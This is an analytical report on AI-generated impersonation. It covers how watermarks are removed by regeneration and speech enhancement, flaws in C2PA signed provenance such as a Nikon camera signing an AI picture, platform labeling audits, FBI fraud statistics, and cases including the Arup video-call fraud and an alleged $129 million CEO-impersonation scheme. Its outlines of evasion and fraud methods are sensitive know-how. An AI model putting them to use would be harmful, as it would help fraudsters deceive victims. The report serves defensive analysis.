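The user of an open-weight generator can delete a separate watermarking step or, if the mark is in the starting noise, supply different noise. A mark in the weights is harder to avoid because there is no separate step to skip, but the user can still alter the weights or apply a removal method to the output.

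Gowal and colleagues point out that watermarks become particularly easy to remove once the marking models are public, and that false positives then become the bigger worry. AudioSeal's code is open, so an outsider can add its signal to a genuine recording. A payload that depends on a private key would help tell the company's own marks from such copies. It would not help with generators that never add a watermark, which is why, Voss notes, Google's detector misses most open-source models.

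### Whether casual users are the problem

Gowal and colleagues call perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks on Google's SynthID difficult and expensive. Defenders of watermarks usually argue, probably rightly, that most people who make a misleading picture use a popular app and won't bother to remove the watermark. In July 2026 a hoax image of the US senator Mitch McConnell spread across several platforms, partly as screenshots, and the SynthID mark survived, which exposed the hoax, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*.

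However, somebody had to check that picture for a watermark. Since August 2026, Google has let users remove the visible mark from its AI content, leaving only the invisible one (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*). By May 2026, people had used the check in the Gemini app 50 million times, while Google had marked over 100 billion images and videos, according to a daily.dev summary. That is about one check for every 2,000 marked items. Checks built into search engines and browsers should raise the share, but a famous senator's picture will still attract more checks than a local official's.

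Watermarking works much less well against fraud. A group that steals millions by impersonating executives has good reason to pick a tool that doesn't watermark its output, and can pay someone to set it up. Its victims usually hear the fake on a call, with no file to check and no reason to suspect a fake. Watermarks are more useful against smaller criminals who rent a commercial voice-cloning service. If the service marks its output, someone records the call, and the mark survives the phone line, the payload might lead investigators to the service, but only after the loss.

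Removing watermarks is also getting faster. Cao and colleagues measured more than 700 seconds per picture for UnMarker on a data-center chip and half a second for the faster version of their own method. At those speeds, a 30-second video of 900 frames would take UnMarker a week and the faster method under eight minutes. The faster method did not fully erase one of the two video watermarks they tested, since the decoder still read 76% of its bits.

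### What better generation does to a mark

Better generators make marks easier to remove, as the theory predicted, because the tools that regenerate a picture or clean up a voice are generators themselves. More realistic output doesn't make a mark harder to read. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026), the general-purpose model GPT-4o left one well-known mark detectable in only 56% of pictures, and one version of UnMarker, a specialized removal tool, left it detectable in 18%. For speech, *The Vulnerability of Neural Audio Watermarks under Speech Enhancement* (2026) compared several kinds of noise-reduction software and found that the kind built on generative language models removed marks most effectively. Holding back new models would not prevent removal, since Cao and colleagues relied on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old open model.

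Marking schemes improve too, and SynthID survives ordinary edits much better than older rivals do. But for files already in circulation, a company can update only the decoder, so an attacker can use the latest tools against a mark made in 2023. This matters less for impersonation, where the fake is usually new.

The larger effect of progress is probably that impersonators can avoid generators that add watermarks. For example, they can use LTX 2.3, an open-source generator. Volunteers called its first-frame clips fake about as often as they called real footage fake. Anyone using it can turn off any watermarking step, so there is no mark to remove.

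## Signed provenance and what audits of platforms find

Watermark detectors can't identify fakes from generators that add no watermark. Signed provenance can still help, because people can sign their genuine recordings whatever tools impersonators use. The main standard, C2PA, comes from a coalition formed in 2021 from an Adobe project and a joint project of Microsoft and the BBC. The first consumer camera to support it was Leica's M11-P in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

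### One photograph from camera to reader

*Content Credentials* (Wersényi and Koech, 2026) explains the parts of the record that a camera supporting C2PA creates when, for example, a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a mayor. The camera writes a set of assertions, which are separate statements about the picture, such as the camera model and the fact that a sensor captured it. Another assertion contains a hash, a short number computed from the picture's bytes, however large the file is. Changing one byte gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another picture with the same hash.

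The camera then ties the assertions together in a claim and signs it with its private key. A certificate authority, an organization that vouches for signers, issues a certificate linking the matching public key to the camera or its maker. A timestamp service can add a dated token to show when the camera signed the claim. The assertions, claim and signature form a manifest, which the camera usually stores inside the picture file.

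When the photographer crops the picture, the bytes change and the camera's hash no longer matches. An editing program that supports C2PA writes a second manifest, which lists the crop, contains a new hash and refers to the earlier version as an "ingredient". The program signs this manifest with its own key. A reader who relies on the full history now has to trust the software maker as well as the camera maker.

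The newspaper then uploads the picture to its website and a social network. Both typically make a smaller, recompressed copy, often without the manifest. Keeping the old manifest wouldn't be enough, because its hash wouldn't match the copy. To continue the chain, the platform would have to sign its own manifest recording the resizing. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) suggest that platforms explore this.

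If a manifest does reach the reader, software called a validator checks that the signature is valid and that the signer's certificate comes from an issuer on a trusted list. It then recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. If all the checks pass, the reader can see that a camera captured the picture and that someone cropped it.

### What a valid credential proves

| Question about the mayor's picture | What a valid credential establishes |
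| --- | --- |
| Has anyone changed it since the last signing? | No, for the parts of the file that the hash covers |
| Who signed it? | Someone with access to a key that a trusted authority certified |
| Did a camera sensor capture this scene? | Only that the signer claims so |
| When and where? | A claim that may lie outside the protected parts |
| Is the caption true? | Nothing |

Young and colleagues at Microsoft, which helped to found C2PA, acknowledge that trust in the content depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* adds that a provenance check can't reveal events that nobody recorded. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that a manifest listing a human author can pass the cryptographic checks even if an AI model made the picture. A photographer can also take a genuine, correctly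 signed photograph of a screen showing a deepfake.

The guarantee about unchanged bytes also has gaps. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) is the first formal analysis of C2PA's core protocols. The standard lets a signer leave parts of a file out of the hash, for example so that a photographer can later remove a location. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves out its GPS data. The team inserted a false location into a signed Pixel picture, and a certified validator displayed it without a warning. They also replaced timestamps without detection.

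Valid provenance records can also fail validation later. A picture from a pilot program run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file was unchanged. The team attributes such failures partly to expired certificates and advises against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures.

Their finding that C2PA fails all its security goals is less serious for impersonation than it sounds. Changing the date or place on a genuine clip of a politician can make it misleading, but it doesn't change what the politician says. To pass off a fabricated scene as a camera original, an attacker can photograph it on a screen, steal a signing key or use a device that will sign pictures it didn't take.

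### When a camera signs a fake

Nikon's Z6III became such a device soon after it gained C2PA support on August 27, 2025. Nikon's launch notice presented the feature as protection against falsified images. The photographer Adam Horshack then found that, in multiple-exposure mode, the camera could sign images it had not captured. He eventually got it to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airplane, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) recounts.

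Nikon confirmed a problem on September 4, suspended the service and told users it would invalidate the certificates it had issued. However, cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's cloud service. Validators kept accepting the signatures because by default they didn't check whether an issuer had revoked a certificate. Horshack's pictures failed validation only when someone turned that check on.

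Golaszewski and colleagues report that Adobe's validator still marked a signature from the camera as valid more than six months after the revocation, which they date to November 2025. Another validator marked it as invalid, and neither showed the revocation.

C2PA made revocation checks optional to protect privacy, because the only method it allows is asking an online service about a particular certificate, which can reveal something about what a viewer is looking at. The team argues that software could instead download a list of all revoked certificates and search it privately, but the standard forbids this. The gap in the protection of GPS data also began as a privacy feature.

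Nikon isn't the only maker affected. In August 2026, Buchanan published an AI-generated picture that verifies as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel camera app (*C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*). The app has the highest security rating that C2PA currently defines.

Young and colleagues concluded that an ordinary offline camera can't provide high-confidence provenance, and that devices need to sign inside a secure enclave, a protected part of the hardware. They consider signing in a well-guarded data center much safer. As a result, AI-generated pictures from large companies get the strongest signatures, while someone trying to prove that a recording is real usually relies on weaker ones.

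### What happens after upload

For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post journalists made a video with OpenAI's Sora in October 2025 and confirmed that it carried a C2PA record naming OpenAI and generative AI. They then posted it to eight social platforms with the default settings. The test used only one clip, but all eight platforms removed the record, even though several of the companies help run C2PA. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, a note about "altered or synthetic content" in the video's description, which they had to click to open.

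A platform can read the record during upload, add a label and then discard the record, so labels need a separate test. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, published one the same month. It uploaded 516 posts with AI images and videos to Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labeled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label the output of their own generators.

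The second round, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (March 2026), tested more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest labeled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled only 15 of 105, or 14%, and was the only platform that hadn't improved.

The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, explained much of the pattern. OpenAI and Google write signed C2PA records, but in different versions. Meta uses an unsigned metadata tag that many platforms don't read.

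| Platform | Reads signed C2PA records? | Reads Meta's unsigned tag? | AI posts labeled, March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LinkedIn | Yes | No | 67% |
| Pinterest | OpenAI's but not Google's | Yes | 67% |
| Instagram | Apparently not | Yes, for some images | 14% |

LinkedIn missed Meta's output and Pinterest missed Google's, which would explain their identical scores if the sample was split about evenly among the three companies. Most of these failures look easy to fix. IPTC recommends that every generator write both kinds of record, though an unsigned tag is only a stopgap because anyone can edit or delete it.

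The audits tested almost the best case for labeling. They used posts made with large companies' generators and checked whether the platforms would detect the marks those tools had added. An impersonator can take a screenshot or use a generator that writes no record, and then even a platform that read every format would have no record to show.

Accurate records can also mislead if the label is too short. In one of Young and colleagues' scenarios, an attacker uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine photograph. The tool truthfully records an AI edit, but a platform displays only an "AI" label, which discredits the whole picture. A politician could use this to dismiss real evidence. The researchers recommend showing which part changed, with a small copy of the original where possible.

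### How rare signed news photographs are

Signed photographs are rare even on news sites. For *C2PA content credentials*, IPTC's software collected pictures from news sites in many countries and checked them for manifests. By the run of July 1, 2026, it had found manifests in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%. Thirteen were valid. One had an expired certificate, and the bytes of another image had changed after signing, which usually happens when a site's delivery system recompresses images.

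The count had risen from four in May, but four of the 15 images came from IPTC's own website. OpenAI had signed six, IPTC four, Adobe three and Canva, a design service, two. No camera maker is on that list, although an Adobe manifest can contain an earlier record from a camera. The crawl can't distinguish a photograph that nobody signed from one whose record the site removed.

At that rate, a missing record is almost no evidence that a picture is fake. Even if no fakes were signed, the missing record would multiply the odds of a fake by only about 1.002.

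The shortage begins with cameras and publishers. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) reported that camera makers said they were still debating how to introduce the feature. They were waiting for news organizations to adopt the system, while news organizations were waiting for more cameras to support it. Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones added a provenance record only to pictures with AI edits.

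Publishing systems are another obstacle. Only three of nine major platforms accepted signed files automatically in a June 2026 test by AI Identifiers, according to Rubin Lake's *Digital Provenance*. File-transfer limits, moderation steps and old content-management software prevented this on the other six. Participants at a June 2026 event told Tech Policy Press that the standard is difficult to put into practice, partly because it affects every step of making and publishing content.

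### Recovering a lost record

If a platform removes the manifest, a watermark can still point a validator to a stored copy of it. Fingerprinting software, which doesn't need an embedded signal, reduces the image to a short code and searches a database for similar codes. The code changes little when someone resizes or recompresses the image.

*Content Credentials* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and Australian, Canadian and British agencies, recommends using a watermark and a fingerprint alongside the signed record. It cites experiments that recovered records even from printed pictures.

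Recovered records are usually weaker evidence than intact ones. Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from manifest, watermark and fingerprint checks. Only 20 gave high confidence, and in all of them either the manifest was still attached and its hash matched the file, or a watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched.

Both require an exact match, which a recompressed copy doesn't have. After an ordinary upload, a watermark can therefore indicate where a picture came from, but it can't prove that nobody has altered the picture since. Someone could swap a face in a marked photograph and leave enough of the watermark for the lookup to return the genuine record. A person who compared the altered picture with the original would notice the swap, but a viewer who saw only a badge would not.

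The Microsoft team suggests showing the public only high-confidence results and leaving the rest to investigators. That would avoid false reassurance, but as long as platforms recompress uploads, most posts would have no result to show. Platforms could fix this by checking each file on arrival and signing the copy they make. From January 2027, California will require large platforms to keep provenance data where technically feasible.

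Fingerprints are even less reliable, because different pictures can produce the same code and a person has to review the matches. *Authenticated Contradictions* also warns that an attacker can design a picture to match someone else's fingerprint or watermark and so inherit a legitimate history. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* notes that a conflict between the watermark and the signed history can still be useful, because it gives a reviewer a specific reason to investigate.

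### Privacy objections

A record that proves where a recording came from can also expose the person who made it. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker uses editing software that supports C2PA because her distributors require it, and the software asked for her name, email address and country during installation. She later films corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass the footage to reporters anonymously, but the file could identify her even though she used no AI. WITNESS generally supports transparency rules for AI but objects to how developers build these systems.

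C2PA is meant to be optional, and users can redact some details. But the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* found that some kinds of information can't be redacted and that products built on the standard may not follow its privacy guidance. In its own assessment of possible harms, C2PA acknowledges that redacted information may remain accessible and that governments could misuse the system.

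Anonymity also conflicts with the idea of treating unsigned media as suspect. PetaPixel argued that, in an ideal system, nobody should trust an image without a record, so fakes wouldn't need labels. The NSA paper argues instead that a missing record shouldn't by itself make media less trustworthy, because people may have good reasons to withhold one. PetaPixel's rule would stop more fakes if almost everyone signed, but it would also discredit witnesses who film abuse on an old phone or remove the record for safety.

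### Progress and overpromising

Supporters of the standard can point to real progress. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* reports more than 6,000 members, up from the 4,000 the NSA paper gave a year earlier. It also highlights the Pixel 10 phone, which made signing available to ordinary users, and Sony's PXW-Z300, a professional video camera. The initiative, which Adobe leads, describes Content Credentials as "no longer theoretical".

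The C2PA Conformance Program, which began in 2025, certifies products that create or check provenance records. The initiative says the program ensures that these products behave consistently. Golaszewski and colleagues found certified validators that disagreed about the same picture, and they say that certification relies largely on companies' own reports, without anyone examining the product or its code. With version 2.3 of the standard, the program started to set security levels for signing certificates. Version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro also adopted some of the team's suggestions, but version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of the remaining ones.

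On July 27, 2026, C2PA (2026) announced that TikTok had joined its steering committee, which guides the standard's development. By then, TikTok had labeled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated, using Content Credentials, watermarks and creators' declarations. The announcement doesn't include the number of labels that came from signed records or the amount of AI content that went unlabeled. Membership is also weak evidence of what a platform does, since Meta was already on the committee when Instagram came last in Indicator's audit.

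Critics mainly object that supporters promise too much. Rubin Lake cites a commentary from RAND, an American research institute, titled *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*, as a warning about what these systems can do for security. Golaszewski and colleagues say promotional material overstates what C2PA does, and they fear that policymakers will trust it too much.

Both sides consider the underlying cryptography sound and want wider use of a corrected standard, but they differ on whether people should rely on the standard now. Current tools are already useful to a newsroom checking a picture from its own photographer, whose camera and editing software it knows. The audits suggest that someone looking at a stranger's social media post will rarely find a provenance record to check.

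### Why adoption matters more than realism

A validator checks a picture's signature, not its appearance, so better generators don't make signatures easier to forge. But AI progress can still weaken provenance indirectly. Buchanan argues that language models are helping people find security flaws in phones faster than Google can ship fixes, and a compromised phone may sign content its camera didn't capture.

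Provenance is most useful against impersonation when the person at risk consistently signs their media. The NSA paper notes that an unsigned fake is then harder to pass off as theirs. A head of government's office could start signing every official video now, but voters would have to know about the practice and see the videos somewhere that keeps the provenance record. Signing also would not help against a fake presented as a leaked recording, because nobody expects a leak to carry an official signature.

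Provenance does very little to protect someone during a live call. C2PA records normally travel with files, and someone listening to a caller has no file to check. An impostor won't supply a record, and the victim can't infer anything from its absence because genuine calls lack one too. A company could in principle build signing into its own video system so that an unsigned call from the finance director would stand out, but hanging up and dialing the director's known number gives much the same assurance without new equipment.

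## Impersonation fraud in official statistics and case records

Most impersonation fraud reaches the victim as a call, message or advertisement with no provenance record to check. Police and regulators have plenty of data on the losses, but they mostly record the story the fraudster told, such as a romance or an urgent invoice, and seldom record the tool the fraudster used.

### What the FBI counts

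The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints of online crime from the public in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). About 2% of the complaints (22,364) and 4% of the losses ($893 million) had a link to AI. The FBI had not published such a figure before, as KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) notes, so there is no trend to report yet.

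| Crime type | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses from that crime type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Tech and customer support fraud | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
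| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |

Business email compromise means tricking a company into sending money by hijacking or imitating an email, phone or meeting account that it trusts. The FBI's table lists 26 crime types, but they add up to only about 13,500 complaints and $799 million, so many AI-related complaints are not assigned a type there. People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints and lost 39% of the money.

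The $893 million covers complaints the FBI labels "AI related", which means any complaint that refers to AI, so it is not limited to cases of copied faces and voices. The FBI's examples include chatbots that write emails in a chief executive's name and software that keeps up thousands of different conversations with possible investors. A complaint about a fake "AI trading" platform would also qualify, even if the fraudsters used no synthetic media.

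Business email compromise and "distress" calls, in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble, are the categories closest to AI impersonation of someone the victim knows. The FBI puts distress losses at just over $5 million. Together the two categories make up about 4% of AI-related losses, and some of the business cases involved only written messages. Investment fraud accounts for most of the AI-related losses, but the FBI does not separate victims who saw a fake video of a celebrity from those who only chatted with an invented adviser.

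The figure probably also misses many cases, because it counts only complaints that mention AI, and a victim fooled by a good clone has no reason to mention it. The FBI notes that AI-related losses made up $632 million of the more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud, and takes this as evidence that many victims do not realize AI was involved. That inference is weak, since plenty of investment fraud works without AI.

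A single criminal case gives a better reason to suspect an undercount. US prosecutors allege that one group impersonated executives and took $129 million from companies between July 2024 and February 2026. Spread evenly, that is about $77 million a year, or two and a half times the FBI's 2025 total for AI-related business email compromise. The comparison is rough because some victims were outside the United States and may never have complained to the FBI, and others may have reported the crime as a different type. Other errors inflate the count, as when a victim blames AI for the work of a skilled human mimic.

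Dollar losses are a poor measure of some impersonation. For example, the FBI describes fake voices in online job interviews, where the impostor mainly wants access to the employer's computer network.

### Other official figures and the forecasts

Investment scams took $7.9 billion in 2025, according to a US Federal Trade Commission figure cited by AARP, an American organization for older people. That is close to the FBI's $8.6 billion. The two agencies' reports probably overlap, so their totals should not be added together, and neither total measures the use of AI. In Canada, victims lost C$103 million to cryptocurrency investment scams in roughly the first half of 2025, according to the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre figure in CP24 (2025). The centre warned specifically about deepfake endorsements by public figures, but its total covers all crypto investment scams.

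The regular British and Hong Kong figures have the same limitation. When customers are tricked into making payments, UK Finance, the banks' trade body, classifies the payments by the fraudster's pretext. Hong Kong's police count deception cases by type of scam. Both therefore put a fake chief executive who sends an email in the same category as one who appears on a video call.

Forecasts by companies that sell fraud detection, or advise banks on it, are not comparable with official statistics. The most widely quoted comes from the consultancy Deloitte, which projected in 2024 that generative AI could raise US fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. The starting figure is just under the $12.5 billion in total losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2023, so the projection is a scenario for fraud in general. Comparing it with the $893 million makes AI impersonation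 look far larger than anyone has measured.

Case records cover far fewer frauds, but they do show what the victim saw and at which point somebody could have stopped the money.

### The Arup video conference

The finance worker in Ofcom's example, who sent fraudsters £20 million after a video call, worked in Hong Kong for Arup, a British engineering firm. Hong Kong police described the case in February 2024, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim.

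The employee first received a message about a secret transaction that appeared to come from the firm's chief financial officer (CFO) in Britain, and suspected phishing. The employee was then invited to a video conference where the CFO and several colleagues seemed to be present, but all the other participants were fake. Police believed that the fraudsters had prepared the footage in advance from real video of the staff. The fake participants gave instructions and hardly conversed. The employee then made 15 transfers totalling about HK$200 million to five Hong Kong bank accounts, and discovered the fraud about a week later by asking head office.

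| Step | Defense that could have acted | Whether it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Message about a secret transaction | The employee's own doubt, followed by a call to the finance chief on a known number | The doubt was there, but the call did not happen in time |
| Video conference | Passive detection during the call | No public account mentions any |
| Instructions to pay | Approval by a second person who had not been on the call | If the firm required it, it did not stop the payments |
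| 15 transfers to five accounts | A hold or a check by the bank | The payments went through |
| Question to head office | Out-of-band verification | It worked, about a week too late |

The quality of the fake mattered here because the conference overcame a suspicion that the message had raised, but the required quality was modest. The fraudsters did not need a face that could respond live, because it is not unusual for a finance chief to give orders and leave. The employee could have doubted one face, but the conference showed several familiar ones that appeared to confirm each other.

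A detector might have helped Arup, even one that wrongly flagged about a fifth of genuine clips, as the best commercial video tool did in Chandra and colleagues' tests. Arup could have tolerated that many false alarms if it had run the tool only on calls that led to a request for money and phoned the finance chief after each alarm. For payments this large, though, a firm might as well make that phone call every time.

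### The alleged $129 million scheme

The larger case has yet to come to trial. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit on November 5, 2026, and announced it in the Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title uses the prosecutors' term for AI. Police arrested two of the men in Spain and the third in Britain between June and September, and the United States has asked for their extradition. The details that follow are the prosecutors' allegations. No court has convicted any of the three on these charges, and Sheetrit's lawyers deny them, according to *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (Heaton, 2026).

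*3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes the alleged method. Most of its steps offered a different chance to stop the payment.

1. **An email in the chief executive's name.** It usually went to someone in accounting and asked for help with a confidential transaction. Brinsa, in *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money*, quotes one that an employee of a New York investment bank received on October 8, 2024. The sender had used an electronic signature service, and the message included a nondisclosure agreement and named an outside lawyer whom the employee should phone. A mail filter that looks for suspicious senders may well let a message from a legitimate signature service through. A call to the chief executive's office would have exposed it, but the agreement gave the employee a reason not to make one.
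2. **A phone or video call.** Here the group allegedly used AI to copy the chief executive's voice and sometimes image. This is the one step where passive detection would have had the chief executive's copy to examine, and the public accounts mention no victim that used it.
3. **A conversation with the lawyer.** The fake executive told the employee to contact an attorney at a major law firm, whom the group was also ready to impersonate. Calling the law firm's published number would have worked. An employee who used the contact details supplied with the request would have felt that they were checking, while talking to the same group.
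4. **The wire transfer.** The fake lawyer gave the payment instructions. A second approver or the bank could still have refused.
5. **Conversion into cryptocurrency.** The receiving accounts were in nine countries, including Portugal, Singapore and China, and the group then allegedly converted the money to hide its source. An early report gives the FBI's recovery team its best chance of freezing a transfer, but an employee who has promised secrecy is likely to report late.

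At the New York investment bank, the defense at the fourth step was in place, and the back office stopped a wire that an employee had authorized. Prosecutors describe the scheme as an attempt to take about $2.85 million. Brinsa's account does not explain what made the back office suspicious. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) lists losses from six victims that did pay, the largest being $11.6 million from a British financial technology company and $5.2 million from a Florida pet food company. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) puts the sum of the six at $31.9 million, so three quarters of the alleged total has no public breakdown.

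The indictment also describes thousands of targeted companies. If the other victims lost about as much on average as the six, roughly 24 companies paid, or around 1% of the targets at most. That estimate depends heavily on six losses that may not be typical, and nobody has published how the other companies escaped. Some employees probably ignored the email, so the failures are weak evidence of how convincing the voices were. They suggest that a fraudster can profit even if the method fails almost every time, because one success brings in millions.

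Much of the alleged deception needed no AI. Prosecutors say that Soall mainly played British lawyers and worked from a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call", which included language to discourage employees from talking to colleagues. According to Brinsa, if an employee asked whether anyone else had signed the nondisclosure agreement, the scripted answer was that the boss had expected the question and that nobody else had signed yet. An accountant has probably never heard the partner at the outside firm speak, so the caller only has to sound like a lawyer, not like a particular person.

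Heaton, who writes for a British technology advisory firm, argues that the fraud succeeded because companies let a convincing voice authorize a payment, and that the second voice was there to keep anyone from checking. The New York attempt supports this argument, since the employee believed the story but no money moved. The copied voice still mattered, however, because it made an odd email seem like an instruction from the boss.

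### The false Marco Rubio

In July 2025 the Washington Post reported on a State Department cable about an impostor posing as Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The impostor had opened an account on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with a display name that looked like a State Department email address. The impostor used AI to imitate Rubio's voice and writing style and contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, leaving voicemails for at least two of them. According to the cable, the impostor was probably trying to get access to information or accounts.

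Nobody is known to have fallen for the Rubio impersonation attempts, and a US official told the Associated Press that they were not very sophisticated. They are useful evidence because the recipients had protections that an accounts clerk often lacks. A foreign minister has staff who arrange calls with other governments and can ask the State Department whether a message is genuine without offending anyone. An unexpected Signal message from Rubio is also an unusual way to arrange such a conversation.

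Technical defenses had a better chance against the voicemail than they would have had against a live call, because the recipient of a recording has time to run a detector or look for a watermark, although a clean result would not prove it genuine. Signal lets users choose their own display names, so the name did not help verify the sender. Payment rules did not apply because the impostor did not ask for money, and for the same reason the case adds nothing to loss totals.

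Public warnings did not end this kind of impersonation. On May 15, 2025, a month before the Rubio messages, the FBI warned about a messaging campaign that impersonated senior US officials. On December 19, it announced that the campaign was continuing. The warnings may still have made recipients more careful, which would not show up in the number of attempts.

### The Mark Carney advertisements

The Canadian cases involve ordinary people who had nobody to consult. In June 2026 CTV News reported that an 86-year-old woman in Sault Ste. Marie, Ontario, had lost more than C$900,000. According to her account in Toronto Life's *An Ontario senior lost $900,000 in a crypto scam*, she saw a Facebook advertisement in summer 2025 in which Prime Minister Mark Carney appeared to promote a cryptocurrency platform, and she assumed it was trustworthy.

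Another victim, a woman in Acton, Ontario, saw a fake Carney while watching craft videos and told reporters, "It looked exactly like Mark Carney, it was Mark Carney." CP24's *‘I couldn’t stop crying’* (2026) gives her loss as $83,000 in the headline and $13,000 in the opening sentence. A year earlier, CP24 had reported on a similar case, in which a couple, both in poor health, lost part of their life savings while hoping to add to their retirement savings.

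The platform that carried the advertisement had the first chance to act. Researchers at the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian university center, tracked these campaigns on Facebook for *The Sources and Response to Scams Using AI and Fake News Websites*. By one morning in April, Facebook's owner, Meta, had removed 41% of the fraudulent pages they identified, and by the end of that day it had removed 55%. Removed material often came back in a slightly different form, including altered versions of the Carney videos. Several of the linked websites showed their fake news articles only to visitors with Canadian internet addresses and harmless content to everyone else, so a reviewer in another country would have found nothing wrong.

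The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy separately found seven Carney deepfakes in the advertisements. Most imitated CBC or CTV news broadcasts, so they used the broadcaster's authority as well as the prime minister's.

Platforms could catch these advertisements without a deepfake detector by holding back any in which a serving prime minister appears to sell cryptocurrency investments. Serving prime ministers do not sell such investments, so the rule would work equally well against a perfect fake. It would require software that recognizes the prime minister's face, which is much easier than deciding whether the video is synthetic. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre similarly tells viewers to be wary of public figures who say something out of character, such as recommending an investment platform.

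The fake video mattered less once the victim had clicked. According to the FBI, victims of such frauds usually see invented profits on a false trading site, receive encouragement or even loans to invest more, and finally have to pay "taxes" and fees to withdraw money that does not exist. Each payment gives a bank another chance to ask questions, and national rules determine whether it must do so or repay the customer. The victim can't call Carney to confirm an offer, and has no claim over the copying of Carney's face because the likeness is his.

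### When the quality of the fake mattered

The quality of the fake probably mattered more at Arup than in the Carney cases. At Arup, a less convincing fake video conference would probably have confirmed the employee's suspicion and prevented the loss. In the Carney cases, the video only had to convince someone who was watching on a small screen and not looking for a fake, and it already did. A more realistic video would presumably persuade some additional viewers, but the total loss probably depended more on how many people saw the advertisement and how many payments each victim could make.

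In the alleged $129 million scheme, a realistic voice could help deceive only the people who heard it. The New York bank's back office had apparently not been on the call, so the quality of the clone would have made no difference there. The same is true of Arup's head office, which identified the fraud as soon as someone asked. In both corporate cases, people outside the conversation could expose the fraud, so the fraudsters used secrecy to keep them out. A confidential deal, a nondisclosure agreement and a ready answer about who else had signed all served that purpose. These tricks are older than voice cloning and cost almost nothing, so the quality of current fakes is a poor measure of a company's risk.

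Investment fraud is harder to interrupt in this way, because a private investor often has no second approver. The payments also tend to involve cryptocurrency. Complaints that mention it make up 84% of the investment losses reported to the FBI, but less than 3% of the losses from business email compromise. Banks can therefore check most corporate transfers, but in investment fraud they may see only a customer moving money to a cryptocurrency exchange.

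All of this evidence understates the importance of realism. When a voice clone is poor, the target usually hangs up, and the call rarely reaches a police file or a newspaper. The recorded cases are mostly those in which the fake was good enough, so the differences among them come from authority, secrecy and payment procedure. As cheap tools improve, fewer calls will fail at the first sentence, and more employees and relatives will face calls where only a check outside the conversation can help them.

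## Political deepfakes and the fate of election laws

Fraud victims can report a payment, but political deepfakes seldom leave that kind of record because their audience pays no money and votes are secret. Researchers therefore count the fakes, and each count depends on where they looked.

### What the collections count

Lin and colleagues tested detectors on political images and videos from a database that Walker, Schiff and Schiff (2024) introduced in *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research*. It holds generated video and images as well as "cheapfakes", which are cruder manipulations. The researchers collected items by hand from English-language social media and news sites, according to a summary by Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute. They used snowball sampling, in which each find leads to others. This method is good for finding many kinds of fakes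 but poor for estimating how common they are. The database probably misses most fakes that circulate in other languages or in private chat groups.

*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, examined cases from a WIRED list of known AI uses in elections around the world in 2024. For each case, it identified the purpose of the AI and estimated the cost of making similar content without it. Half of the uses weren't deceptive, and the deceptive content would have been cheap to make without AI, according to findings quoted by the security expert Schneier in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*. The review concluded that the demand for misinformation matters more than the supply.

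They had predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation disaster, and WIRED could list only the uses that somebody had noticed. Their cost argument is also more convincing for a doctored photograph than for a politician's voice, which takes a good mimic to fake without AI.

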